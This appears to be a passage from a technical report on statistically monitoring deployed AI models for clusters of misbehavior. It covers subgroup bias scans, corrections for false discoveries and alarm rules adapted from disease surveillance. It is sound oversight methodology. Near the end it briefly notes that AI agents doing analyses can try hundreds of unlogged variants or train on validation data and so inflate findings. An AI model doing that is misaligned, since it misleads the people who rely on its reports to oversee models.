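*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) presents the Conditional Bias Scan, which requires the user to name one protected class, such as Black defendants. It then searches for the subgroup of that class that fares worst compared with similar people outside the class, for example Black women compared with non-Black women. The original bias scan would miss such a difference unless the subgroup also stood out from the population as a whole.

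The scan estimates the expected outcome for each member of the class from people outside it, giving more weight to those with similar attributes. It then searches much as the bias scan does, and runs a permutation test.

Boxer and colleagues compared their method, Conditional Bias Scan, with GerryFair and Multiaccuracy Boost, which look for badly treated subgroups while training or correcting a classifier. They made 100 data sets from the attributes in the COMPAS data and added a bias to a random subgroup of a protected class in each. They measured accuracy by dividing the number of people in both the true and the detected subgroup by the number in at least one of them. Conditional Bias Scan was more accurate than the other two methods, although the other two did about as well in some tests where the bias affected the whole protected class.

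The test favored Conditional Bias Scan because every biased subgroup was defined by a selection of attribute values, which is the kind of subgroup the method searches for. Boxer and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may not follow such neat boundaries. They also had to modify both competing methods for the comparison. One of these, GerryFair, uses linear regression, so its subgroups are harder to describe.

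On the real COMPAS scores, they found that among men who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly rated 44% of Black men as high-risk, compared with 19% of other men. The figures by race alone were 42% for Black defendants and 20% for others, so combining race with sex added little to the known racial gap. The original bias scan had found no significant racial bias because it instead measured whether predicted risks matched actual rates of reoffending.

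Conditional Bias Scan requires the user to name one class, which limits its usefulness for finding unknown clusters. But it could work well during a gradual rollout of a new AI model. The company could use conversations with the new model as the class, then search for the kinds of conversation in which the new model does worse than the old one.

### Why no fast method can guarantee to find every subgroup

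*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a classifier that approves only Black men and white women. If the four groups are equally large, the approval rate is 50% for men, women, Black people and white people. Comparing approval rates by race alone or by sex alone therefore reveals no problem, even though the classifier approves no Black women.

"Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering" proves that finding subgroups with unusual approval rates is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts a label somewhat better than guessing, even if no allowed rule predicts it perfectly. Membership in a subgroup with an unusual approval rate helps to predict approvals, and a rule that helps to predict approvals defines such a subgroup.

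Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always solve this learning problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This is true even when subgroups are defined by a simple list of required attributes, such as "Portuguese, long, and at night". Any given polynomial-time method will therefore miss a badly treated subgroup in some data sets, so a scan over many attributes that finds nothing does not prove that no such subgroup exists.

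We can infer little from the theorem about how often this happens in ordinary data. Many useful machine learning methods solve problems that are hard in the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues successfully used simple regressions to look for unfair subgroups in crime data with 18 protected attributes. A company with a few attributes can also still check all 9,702 simple combinations. The amount of data needed is a smaller obstacle than the computing. For yes/no attributes, the number of records needed to estimate the rates in all subgroups grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of subgroups doubles with each added attribute.

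However, Kearns and colleagues measure unfairness by multiplying a subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its rate and the overall rate. For the region of 400 conversations, this is 0.4% × 2 percentage points, or 0.008 points. A region of 10,000 conversations with 130 cases would get 0.03 points, almost four times as much, although its scan score is lower. An audit using this measure could therefore overlook a small region with a high rate of misbehavior.

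Kearns and colleagues also criticize Zhang and Neill for considering all possible subgroups, which they say creates a severe multiple-testing problem and risks overfitting. The bootstrap test accounts for the multiple testing, but overfitting can still produce odd subgroup definitions like the women's list of scores.

Later work extended the hardness result to data that follow a normal distribution. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) proves that finding the worst-treated subgroup is still hard when each subgroup lies on one side of a flat boundary. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, prove that it is hard even if the boundary must pass through the center of the data. Their proof assumes that Learning With Errors, a standard problem in cryptography, is as hard as experts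 believe. A boundary through the center puts half of the data on each side, so the 2026 result doesn't directly concern small clusters.

### Combinations in language models

A subgroup can have a high rate of cases simply because it combines two known problems. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this misleads auditors of language models. Many audits report a combination of identities if the model's treatment of it differs more from average than its treatment of either identity alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher than average on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. Its ratings of a Muslim woman then differ from average by 5 points in total (by Pythagoras's theorem), more than for either identity alone, even though the combination has no effect of its own.

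Rahul and colleagues made 150 data sets in which identities had separate effects but no combined ones. The usual criterion, with a standard permutation test, wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 pairs of identities per data set. Their method, Addis, first predicts the answers by adding up the separate effects, then looks for pairs that differ from this prediction. It wrongly flagged an average of 0.09 pairs per data set.

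The researchers then asked 13 open models to rate 10,000 invented Indian people on 82 questionnaire items about personality and mental health. The usual criterion selected an average of 52 of the 738 pairs per model, while Addis selected 22. About 9 were on both lists. In every model, the strongest combined effects involved gender identity and sexual orientation.

These effects show where a model treats a combination differently, but not necessarily where it does harm. Their direction changed with the wording of the prompt. Addis also reported at least one false pair in 20% of data sets when answers were whole numbers on a short scale, as real questionnaire answers are, because rounding creates small combined effects. An AI judge that rates severity in whole numbers could cause the same problem.

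The search also left out 47 pairs of caste and social class because each had fewer than 50 people, so it missed a combined effect of caste and class. Rahul and colleagues found this effect in 12 of the 13 models when they changed only the caste and class labels in otherwise identical descriptions.

A company looking for misbehavior should use both kinds of expected count. If legal questions triple the rate of cases and long conversations double it, long legal conversations may have six times the usual rate. The company wants to know about these conversations even if the combination has no extra effect. But an engineer looking for a new cause needs to know that the two separate effects are enough to explain the excess.

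Overlapping subgroups can also make one fault look like several. Repantis and colleagues confirmed six patterns in their test with linked tables. Five of the six involved questions that needed more lookups, and the researchers treat these five as signs of a single pattern.

Other researchers create test inputs with particular combinations of attributes instead of relying on those that appear in traffic. *HInter* (2025) changes identity words in a text and looks for cases where changing two words together alters a model's answer but changing either one alone does not. It found such errors when GPT-3.5 judged whether film reviews were positive. This avoids the shortage of data on rare combinations, but testers must choose the attributes in advance.

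A company that has recorded few attributes can use the words in each prompt as attributes. *Divisi* (2025), an interactive tool for exploring subgroups, searched for combinations of words in prompts that drew unsafe responses from language models. Many of the subgroups with the most consistently unsafe responses concerned specific crimes, such as money laundering and cyberattacks. The search also found a small subgroup of prompts containing "addresses" and either "try" or "trying", wording that may have made models more likely to refuse. Such a search could find the phrase "just say yes or no" across many topics, which an embedding might miss, but it won't group requests that express the same idea in different words.

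### Scans of a network's activations

A subset scan can also use the model's activations, the numbers that the nodes of a neural network produce as it processes an input. In *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-Based Subset Scanning*, Cintas, Das and colleagues (2021) recorded the activations for normal inputs. They then gave each activation in a new batch a p-value, the approximate share of normal activations at the same node that were at least as high.

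The scan looks for a group of inputs and a group of nodes that together have more low p-values than expected by chance. Among 1,000 p-values, for example, about 50 should be below 0.05. If 80 are, the Berk-Jones score, which measures this excess, is 8.1. The search alternates between finding the best inputs for the current nodes and the best nodes for the current inputs, using Neill's shortcut at each step.

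Cintas and colleagues tested the method on a network that generated images of handwritten digits, some of which people had labeled creative. When 10% of a batch was creative, the scan's AUC was 0.972, where 1 means it perfectly separates such batches from normal ones and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For single images, the AUC was only 0.531. Weak signs of unusual processing can become detectable when many inputs share them, though a cluster in AI traffic may be far smaller than 10% of a batch.

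*Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023) applied the approach to false statements in the language model OPT 6.7b, using 4,096 nodes in one layer. An AI company would similarly need a set of conversations known to be free of the fault. The scan may also flag conversations about a harmless new topic. It returns only a list of conversations and nodes, so people still have to read the conversations to find out what they have in common and whether the model did anything wrong.

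## Controlling false findings when thousands of regions are tested

In the running example, each of the 5,000 regions has an expected 4 cases a week, but in an average week chance alone gives between four and five regions at least 12. One way to account for this is to rank the week's highest score against the highest scores from simulated weeks. Other methods allow more false findings so that they miss fewer clusters.

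### The Bonferroni correction

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. If a company wants at most a 5% chance of any false finding among 5,000 regions, it reports only regions with a p-value of 0.05/5,000 = 0.00001 or less. This limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false finding across all the tests. The correction works however much the regions overlap, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

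A region of 400 conversations now needs 16 cases to be flagged, because the p-value is about 0.00002 for 15 cases, which is still too high, and 0.000005 for 16. If the model misbehaves there at three times the normal rate, the region will reach 16 cases only 16% of the time. If an employee had named the region in advance, 9 cases would have been enough for a p-value below 0.05, and the company would have found the cluster 84% of the time.

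The table shows how this loss of sensitivity depends on region size. The "detectable rate" is the true rate, as a multiple of the normal 1%, at which the company would find the cluster 80% of the time.

| Conversations in region | Expected cases | Cases needed, named in advance | Detectable rate | Cases needed, one of 5,000 | Detectable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 | 9 | 2.8 | 16 | 4.8 |
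| 1,000 | 10 | 16 | 1.9 | 27 | 3.1 |
| 3,600 | 36 | 47 | 1.5 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 118 | 1.3 | 146 | 1.6 |

The company needs a region of about 3,600 conversations to find a doubled rate reliably. The number of regions matters less than their size. Increasing the number of regions from 5,000 to 5 million would raise the number of cases needed in a region of 400 conversations only from 16 to 21.

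Ali, Cauchois and Duchi (2021), in *The Lifecycle of a Statistical Model*, found a similar pattern in a simplified mathematical model of errors in a deployed system. Suppose k of n inputs lie in the bad region, and d measures how flexible the candidate regions' shapes are. No method can reliably recover the region if average error there rises by much less than √(d × ln(n/k) / k) standard deviations. Finding a rise half as large therefore takes roughly four times as many inputs.

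Many published audits are too small to detect anything but very large differences. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) compared a content-moderation system's errors across languages. The system wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless items whose language was unknown and 4 of 46 in English. With so few items, a gap would have to be about 36 to 41 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 160-question audit by Repantis and colleagues needed a gap of 36 or 37 points. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that audits report their statistical power and their correction for multiple tests as well as their estimates. Without knowing the power, readers can't tell whether an audit that found nothing could have found a cluster.

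Very small p-values also depend heavily on the assumed distribution. The figures above assume that counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the variance is twice the mean, the probability that an ordinary region reaches 16 cases is 0.002 under the negative binomial, a common model, which is about 450 times the Poisson figure. About 11 of the 5,000 regions would then pass the Bonferroni threshold by chance. *Scanning a Poisson Random Field for Local Signals* (Zhang, Yakir and colleagues, 2014) allows for such extra variation in DNA data by using mixtures of Poisson distributions.

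### The false discovery rate

*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) argued that researchers often don't need to avoid every false finding. When they screen chemicals for possible drugs, for example, they can accept some false leads as long as these don't add too much follow-up work.

Let R be the number of findings and V the number of false ones. The family-wise error rate is the probability that V is at least 1. The false discovery rate is the expected value of V/R, with V/R counted as zero when there are no findings. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps this rate at or below a chosen level q:

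1. Calculate a p-value for each of the m regions and sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with q/m, the second smallest with 2q/m, the third with 3q/m, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value on the list that is no higher than its threshold. Report its region and all the regions before it.

With 5,000 regions and a rate of 10%, the fifteenth threshold is 15 × 0.10 / 5,000 = 0.0003. If the fifteenth smallest p-value is at most 0.0003, all 15 findings stand, even if some of the earlier ones missed their own thresholds. At a cutoff of 0.0003, 5,000 ordinary regions would produce 1.5 findings by chance, which is 10% of 15.

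The region with 12 cases has a p-value of about 0.0009, so the company would report it only if at least 46 regions had p-values that low. In an average week, only four or five regions would have such p-values by chance, so the company could report this region only in a week when many others also had strong excesses.

Benjamini and Hochberg applied their procedure to a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. At a level of 5%, the Bonferroni correction found three significant differences, in allergic reactions and two measures of bleeding. Their procedure also found a fourth, a lower death rate with a p-value of 0.0095.

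Auditors of AI models now use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure too. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to flag groups for which a model performs differently. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model to describe how a language model's answers changed after retraining or editing, then tests each description on held-out prompts at a 5% false discovery rate. In one set of prompts, an average of 108 of 135 descriptions passed for a model retrained on another model's reasoning, compared with 41 for a model with edited knowledge.

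The 10% is an average over many weeks, including those without findings. In a week with no real clusters, every finding is false. If a company has real clusters in only one week out of 20, up to about two of the other 19 weeks could produce findings, so weeks with only false findings could outnumber weeks with real ones. Benjamini and Hochberg point out that no procedure can limit the average share of false findings across only the weeks with findings, because that share is always 100% if there are no real clusters.

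### What overlapping regions do

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their result for independent tests, but regions that share conversations tend to have high counts together. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* that the procedure still controls the false discovery rate under a broad kind of positive dependence. Overlap alone probably satisfies this condition. But if the company treats the week's total number of cases as fixed, more cases in one region leave fewer for the others, and the condition may fail.

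For any other kind of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m. For 5,000 regions this sum is about 9.1, so a rate of 10% becomes 1.1%, and the fifteenth smallest p-value must be at most 0.000033. Ali and colleagues use this stricter version when their regions overlap and the ordinary version when they don't.

Neither version prevents one fault from being counted many times. Suppose a single real fault produces 36 overlapping findings. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure also allows about four false findings. If these are in different parts of the traffic, the team sees five separate clusters, four of them false. *False discovery rate for scanning statistics* (Siegmund, Zhang and Yakir, 2011) therefore groups neighboring findings and counts each group as one discovery. The company then has to set its threshold to control the false discovery rate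 among groups. Merging findings after an ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg test shortens the list but does not control that rate.

### How many regions a team can review

Like the Bonferroni correction, ranking the highest score limits the chance of any false finding, but it also accounts for overlap between regions. If overlap made the 5,000 regions equivalent to 1,000 separate ones, a region of 400 conversations would need 15 cases instead of 16 to count as a finding.

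Repantis and colleagues compared the methods on the ten candidate patterns in their test with linked tables. Ranking the maximum at 5% selected three patterns, while Benjamini-Hochberg selected two at 5% and six at 10%. All of these patterns passed a check on the other half of the questions. Testing each pattern separately at 0.05, without correction, selected only four. Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% can be more lenient than this when most candidates have low p-values, because its threshold for the sixth-lowest of ten p-values is 0.06.

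A team that can review only five regions a week should rank the maximum. This will usually give it no findings or a few strong ones, and it wouldn't have time to read the longer list from Benjamini-Hochberg. A team that can review 200 regions should group overlapping regions, then use Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%. If it gets 200 findings, about 20 will be false, which is acceptable for finding 180 real clusters. In weeks with fewer findings, it can also read the flags in regions that just missed the threshold, such as the one with 12 cases.

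### When an AI model proposes the tests

Companies increasingly use language models to look for patterns in other models' behavior. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested several such systems on five tasks. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. The systems chose which patterns to report without using a statistical test. The researchers then tried to reproduce each pattern with 100 new queries and estimated false discovery rates between 40% and 95%.

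They then added a test based on e-values. An e-value can be understood as the amount a bettor has after starting with $1 and betting that a pattern is real. If the pattern isn't real, the expected amount is at most $1, so a large e-value is evidence for the pattern. A version of Benjamini-Hochberg for e-values, called eBH, limits the false discovery rate however the e-values depend on one another. With 5,000 regions and a limit of 10%, eBH accepts 15 findings if each has an e-value of at least 3,333.

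Adding eBH brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, although the rate was higher on some tasks. It also reduced true discoveries by an average of 36% for the same number of queries, partly because eBH users must fix the maximum number of hypotheses in advance, and too high a maximum makes the test unnecessarily strict. The researchers' method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested, but it limits the information about earlier results that the AI model can use to choose the next hypothesis. DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable methods with the same false discovery rate target.

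### Testing down a tree of topics

A company with a tree of topics can test broad topics first, then test subtopics only within those that show significant results. Bogomolov, Peterson and colleagues (2017) developed a procedure for this, TreeBH, in *Testing hypotheses on a tree*. It works down the tree one level at a time, whereas the tree-based scan tests all the branches at once.

Suppose 20 broad topics contain 250 candidate regions each. The company applies Benjamini-Hochberg to the 20 topics at 10%. If two topics pass, it tests only the 500 regions inside them, but multiplies the 10% by the share of topics that passed, 2/20. It therefore tests each group of 250 regions at 1%, which gives the smallest p-value in each group a threshold of 0.01/250 = 0.00004. That threshold would be 0.00002 in an ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg test of all 5,000 regions. If only one topic passes, the two thresholds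 are the same, so testing topics first gives no advantage for a single isolated cluster.

The company can also miss a region with too many cases if it calculates a topic's p-value from the topic's total. Suppose a topic has 5,000 conversations with 50 expected cases, and one of its 250 regions has 16 cases against an expected 4. If the rest of the topic has the expected 46, the total is 62 and the p-value is about 0.06. The topic fails, so the company never examines its regions. Bogomolov and colleagues emphasize the Simes method, which calculates the topic's p-value from those of its regions. It multiplies the smallest by 250, the second smallest by 250/2, and so on, and takes the lowest result. Here that gives at most 0.0012, low enough for the topic to pass.

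### Tests that never stop arriving

Benjamini-Hochberg needs a complete list of p-values, but a company gets new ones every week. Online methods set each threshold before the next result arrives. *PAPRIKA* (2020) describes the original online method, alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008. The analyst starts with an allowance for false findings, uses some of it on every test and gains more with each discovery.

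*Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) gives the rules for a later method called LORD. Suppose a company runs one test a week, using the p-value of the week's highest-ranked region, and wants a false discovery rate of at most 10%. It can start with a budget of 0.05 and add another 0.05 for each finding. It must divide each amount among the following weeks in shares that add up to no more than 1, such as 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/20.

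The first three thresholds are then 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042. If the company makes a finding in the third week, the threshold for the fourth is 0.0275, the sum of 0.0025 from the original budget and 0.025 from the new one.

LORD's weakness is that its threshold keeps falling while nothing is found. After six weeks without a finding, the threshold is 0.0009, which is lower than any p-value that 999 simulations can produce. The company can run more simulations or choose shares that shrink more slowly, but the threshold must still fall because the shares can't add up to more than 1. LORD is therefore a poor choice for a company that expects very few clusters, since a cluster that appears after a quiet year needs much stronger evidence than one that appears just after another finding.

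A related method, SAFFRON, uses none of its error budget on tests with p-values below a chosen level. According to *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), it can make more discoveries than LORD when many of the tested effects are real and strong. The usual proofs for both methods assume independent p-values, but *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends them to positively related tests that are close together in the sequence. Weekly scans could be related in this way if consecutive ones share some data, although repeatedly testing the same stream also needs its own correction.

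### Why a selected region looks worse than it is

If a reported region has 16 cases against an expected 4, its true rate is probably less than four times the normal rate. The company reports a region of this size only if it has at least 16 cases, so the reported weeks are mostly those in which chance raised the count.

| True rate | Chance of at least 16 cases | Average measured rate if reported |
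|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0005% | 4.1 times normal |
| 2 times normal | 0.8% | 4.2 times normal |
| 3 times normal | 16% | 4.4 times normal |
| 5 times normal | 84% | 5.3 times normal |

The measured rate is therefore almost useless for telling whether the true rate is two or three times normal. It overstates the true rate most for clusters the company was unlikely to find, and a stricter threshold makes the overstatement worse.

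Repantis and colleagues found an extreme example in LongBench v2, a public benchmark. In the first part of the data, error rates differed by 36 percentage points depending on one property of the questions. The difference had a p-value of 0.008, but the property was one of 34 candidates, and it did not pass the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure even at a false discovery rate of 10%. In the second part of the data, the difference was only 5 points. To estimate how bad a cluster is, the company needs a fresh sample from the same region.

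### Tests that nobody counts

All these corrections require the company to know how many tests it ran. Suppose an analyst tries four prompts for the AI judge, three embeddings and five numbers of clusters, then reports the most striking of the 60 combinations. If the combinations were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding would be about 95%. The real chance is lower because all 60 use the same traffic, but a reader who sees only the final result can't calculate it.

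Some of these choices are harmless. The analyst can pick the judge prompt that agrees best with human labels on older conversations, because that choice doesn't depend on this week's clusters. Pope and colleagues chose the number of clusters based on the size of the data set and the level of detail they wanted.

If the company has recorded all 60 combinations, it can correct for them as it would for several embeddings, by repeating every search on simulated data. It can simulate the data by shuffling the flags among conversations with the same expected rate, keeping each conversation's flags from all four judge prompts together. Repantis and colleagues similarly use the same shuffle for every pattern, which preserves the relationships between the patterns.

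Running the whole procedure on data with no real clusters also shows whether it works as intended. Repantis and colleagues' procedure estimates its threshold from a limited number of shuffled patterns. In such runs on LongBench v2, it selected at least one false pattern 23% of the time with 100 shuffled patterns and 10% of the time with 1,000. Before auditing real hospital data, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) fixed the regions and simulated outcomes for the patients in them. In one of the audits, the false-flag rate ranged from 1% to 4%, depending on the scenario.

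This kind of correction can't account for unrecorded choices, or for an analyst who rewrites the case definition after reading the flags in a promising region. AI agents make the problem worse because they can try hundreds of variants without anyone noticing. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) warns that an AI model writing analysis code may accidentally train on the validation data, which produces p-values so low that no correction helps. A company should therefore log every search automatically and keep the validation data where the agent can't read it.

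*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) lets the auditor choose each new subgroup after seeing all the earlier results, but the auditor must bet on each new result before seeing it. If the winnings reach 20 times the starting amount, the auditor can conclude, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, that the model performs below the required standard in some subgroup above a minimum size. This sometimes took as few as 20 observations. The test doesn't have to identify the worst subgroup, so the company may still not know where the fault is.

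## Setting alarms for continuous monitoring

Ranking the highest score accounts for the 5,000 regions in one scan, but not for the scans on other days. Suppose a company raises an alarm whenever a daily scan gives a p-value below 0.05. If nothing is wrong, each day has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the company will get one every 20 days on average, or about 18 a year. If the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%.

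Levin-Rector and colleagues consider the usual 0.05 threshold meaningless for daily disease scans. In *Multistate analysis of prospective Legionnaires’ disease cluster detection using SaTScan, 2011–2015*, simulated monitoring at this threshold produced 39 alarms, none of which matched a cluster health departments had already identified.

Adding each day's data to a running total and retesting it doesn't solve the problem. The p-value moves up and down by chance, and it will fall below 0.05 at some point if the company keeps testing for long enough.

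Online methods such as LORD limit the share of alarms that are false, but their thresholds become very strict in quiet periods. Health departments more often decide how often they can accept a false alarm and set a threshold to match.

### Recurrence interval, average run length and detection delay

The recurrence interval is how long monitoring would run, on average, before chance alone produced a result at least as extreme as the one seen. To calculate it, the company divides the time between scans by the p-value. A daily scan with a p-value of 0.01 has a recurrence interval of 1/0.01 = 100 days. New York City's health department and *Detection of Acute Hepatitis C Outbreaks in California Using SaTScan* both use a threshold of 100 days.

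An AI company would probably run a separate scan for each kind of misbehavior. If it scans daily for 20 kinds and sets each scan's threshold to allow an average of one false alarm every 100 days, it should expect 20 × 365 / 100 = 73 false alarms a year.

The average run length is the expected time until a monitoring scheme raises an alarm. When there is no real cluster, it is the expected time until the first false alarm, so longer is better. Detection delay is the time from the start of a real cluster to the first alarm. A stricter threshold lengthens both.

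The table shows this for one region of 400 conversations, chosen in advance, with an expected 4 cases a week. The figures hold if the weeks are independent and the counts follow a Poisson distribution.

| Cases needed for an alarm | Average run length at the normal rate | Average delay if the rate doubles | Average delay if the rate triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 1.1 weeks |
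| 10 | 123 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| 12 | 1,093 weeks | 8.9 weeks | 1.9 weeks |
| 16 | about 200,000 weeks | 122 weeks | 6.4 weeks |

The Bonferroni threshold for 5,000 regions is sixteen cases. A company that applied it to each week separately would take more than two years on average to notice that the rate in this region had doubled.

### The CUSUM and EARS rules

A single-week threshold ignores last week's excess. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page published in 1954, adds up small excesses over time:

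S today = max(0, S yesterday + z − k)

Here z is the difference between the count and its forecast, in standard deviations. The allowance k is usually half the smallest rise the company wants to detect quickly. Subtracting k pulls S back toward zero in ordinary periods. The rule raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose the forecast for the region is 4 cases a week, with a standard deviation of 2. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the CUSUM raises an alarm in the fifth week of this made-up series, although no week has more than 8 cases.

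| Week | Cases | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 8 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that, with these settings, a chart that detects both rises and falls runs for an average of 465 observations before a false alarm. A chart that detects only rises would run about twice as long. Both figures assume normally distributed data and would be too high for counts this small.

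The CDC designed its Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS) for temporary monitoring around events such as the Olympic Games, when there may be little past data. EARS has three rules:

- C1 = (today's count − mean of the previous 7 days) / standard deviation of those 7 days. It raises an alarm above 3.
- C2 uses the same formula, but its 7 baseline days end three days before today. It also raises an alarm above 3.
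- C3 = the sum of max(0, C2 − 1) over today and the previous two days. It raises an alarm above 2.

C2 leaves a gap between the baseline period and the day being tested. This keeps the first days of an outbreak out of the baseline, where they would raise the expected count.

A normally distributed count exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations only 0.13% of the time. But C1 has to estimate the mean and standard deviation from only seven days, which Allévius and Höhle (2018) point out in *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* raises the probability of a false alarm to 1.55% a day. For 20 streams of data, each tracking one kind of misbehavior, that would be about 113 false alarms a year instead of 10. The probability can be even higher when counts are low, and was 9.5% in an example with one or two cases in each baseline period.

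### The published comparison

Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, compared the EARS rules with a CUSUM on simulated daily counts. The CUSUM used forecast errors from a regression on recent data. They tested 12 scenarios with high or low counts and different amounts of seasonal and random variation, and also tried adding day-of-the-week effects. The simulated outbreaks lasted 3 to 15 days and rose steadily to a peak before falling. To make the comparison fair, they set every threshold to give an average of 100 days between false alarms.

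In one scenario, the usual count was about 90 a day and the outbreak added 22.5 at its peak. C1 and C2 caught about 25% to 35% of these outbreaks, while a CUSUM with a 56-day baseline caught nearly 80% of the longest ones. When C1 and C2 caught an outbreak, they could be a day or two faster on average, but that average leaves out the outbreaks they missed. Across the scenarios, the EARS rules generally caught less than 30% of outbreaks, except the largest ones.

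The longer baseline explains only part of the difference. Fricker and colleagues also tested a rule that used the same 56-day regression as the CUSUM but evaluated each day separately, and it still missed more outbreaks than the CUSUM did. But with only seven days of data, the CUSUM did about as well as EARS. The simulated outbreaks were idealized, so the exact percentages may not apply to real data. A 2011 dissertation, *On Development and Performance Evaluation of Some Biosurveillance Methods*, also found that a method with a seasonal forecast did better than a later version of C2 on both real and simulated data.

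The standard EARS thresholds may be a bigger practical problem than the formulas. To get 100 days between false alarms, Fricker and colleagues had to set the C3 threshold anywhere from 3.0 to 18.2, depending on the scenario, so the standard threshold of 2 would have given false alarms more often than that in every scenario. An AI company should therefore set a separate threshold for each stream instead of using "three standard deviations" everywhere.

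A CUSUM tracks an already defined stream, so it can't find an unlabeled region by itself. *Evaluation of Scan Methods Used in the Monitoring of Public Health Surveillance* (2007) found that a CUSUM for Poisson counts typically detected a rise faster than a scan that searched only over time. It makes sense to use a CUSUM for the total count of each kind of misbehavior and a scan for smaller regions.

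### The dispute over prospective scans

Statisticians disagree about whether the recurrence interval is a good way to set alarms for repeated scans. *On the use and evaluation of prospective scan methods for health-related surveillance* (Woodall, Marshall and colleagues, 2008) shows that the interval leaves out important aspects of performance.

The number of separate false alarms depends on how long each one lasts. If a scan uses the last 30 days of data, today's data overlap with yesterday's by 29 days, so a chance excess can keep producing alarms. With a recurrence interval of 100 days, a new false alarm begins every 100 days on average if each lasts one day, but only every 500 days if each lasts five. For the company with 20 daily scans, 73 chance results a year could mean 73 separate false clusters if each lasts one day, or about 15 if each lasts five.

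*Evaluation of Scan Methods* shows that the usual relationship between the recurrence interval and the average time to an alarm no longer holds when results on nearby days are correlated. It suggests measuring the average time between separate alarm episodes and the average length of an episode. The time between episodes is a better guide to how many investigations an AI company should expect.

Correa, Assunção and Costa (2014), in *A critical look at prospective surveillance using a scan statistic*, strongly oppose repeated scans with SaTScan's usual alarm rules. They argue that the nominal significance level is unrelated to the recurrence interval or the average run length, and that in some cases the average run length may be infinite, which makes the method ineffective.

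Kulldorff and Kleinman replied in 2015 that one of the three cases in the critique shows the expected result and that the objections in the other two rest on misunderstandings, according to Allévius and Höhle's summary of the exchange. Correa and colleagues answered that the method still fails to account for future scans. In 2016 Tango criticized both sides. Tango considered it unrealistic to plan for an indefinite number of future scans, and thought the average run length gives too little information about where an outbreak is. Tango also objected to Kulldorff's practice of taking the total number of cases as given, which can hide a rise that affects every region.

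The recurrence interval correctly describes the expected number of chance results if each day's p-value is accurate. On average, one result in 100 will have a p-value of 0.01 or less by chance, even if the days are correlated. This is enough for a team that wants to know how many alarm days to expect. The critics are right that the recurrence interval doesn't give the probability of a false alarm within a year, the time until the first one or the detection delay. There is little dispute left about the 0.05 threshold, since Kulldorff co-wrote the New York tutorial that rejects it.

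A monitoring scheme can have an infinite average run length and still be effective. If a scheme has only a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, its average run length without clusters is infinite, because it usually never raises one. Its effectiveness depends on how quickly it detects real clusters.

Inaccurate p-values may matter more in practice than this dispute. Allévius and Höhle scanned German meningitis data every month with a p-value threshold that should have given one false alarm in five years, but the scan raised alarms during much of a two-year period. Some of these alarms reflected a confirmed cluster around Aachen, but Allévius and Höhle think the Poisson model was probably a poor fit for data with so many zeros. They also cite Neill's tests on three medical data sets, which needed a much stricter threshold than planned to keep false alarms at an acceptable level.

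### Tests that remain valid whenever the company stops

Some newer methods, such as the adaptive audit by Zhou and colleagues, keep their guarantee however often the company looks at the results and whenever it stops. They use bets like those described in the previous section. To bet that a region's rate has multiplied by q, the bettor starts with $1 and multiplies it each week by:

q^c × e^(−(q − 1)E)

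Here c is the number of cases that week and E is the expected number. If the rate is normal, this factor averages 1, so the chance that the winnings ever reach $20 is at most 5%, even if the company checks them every week for years.

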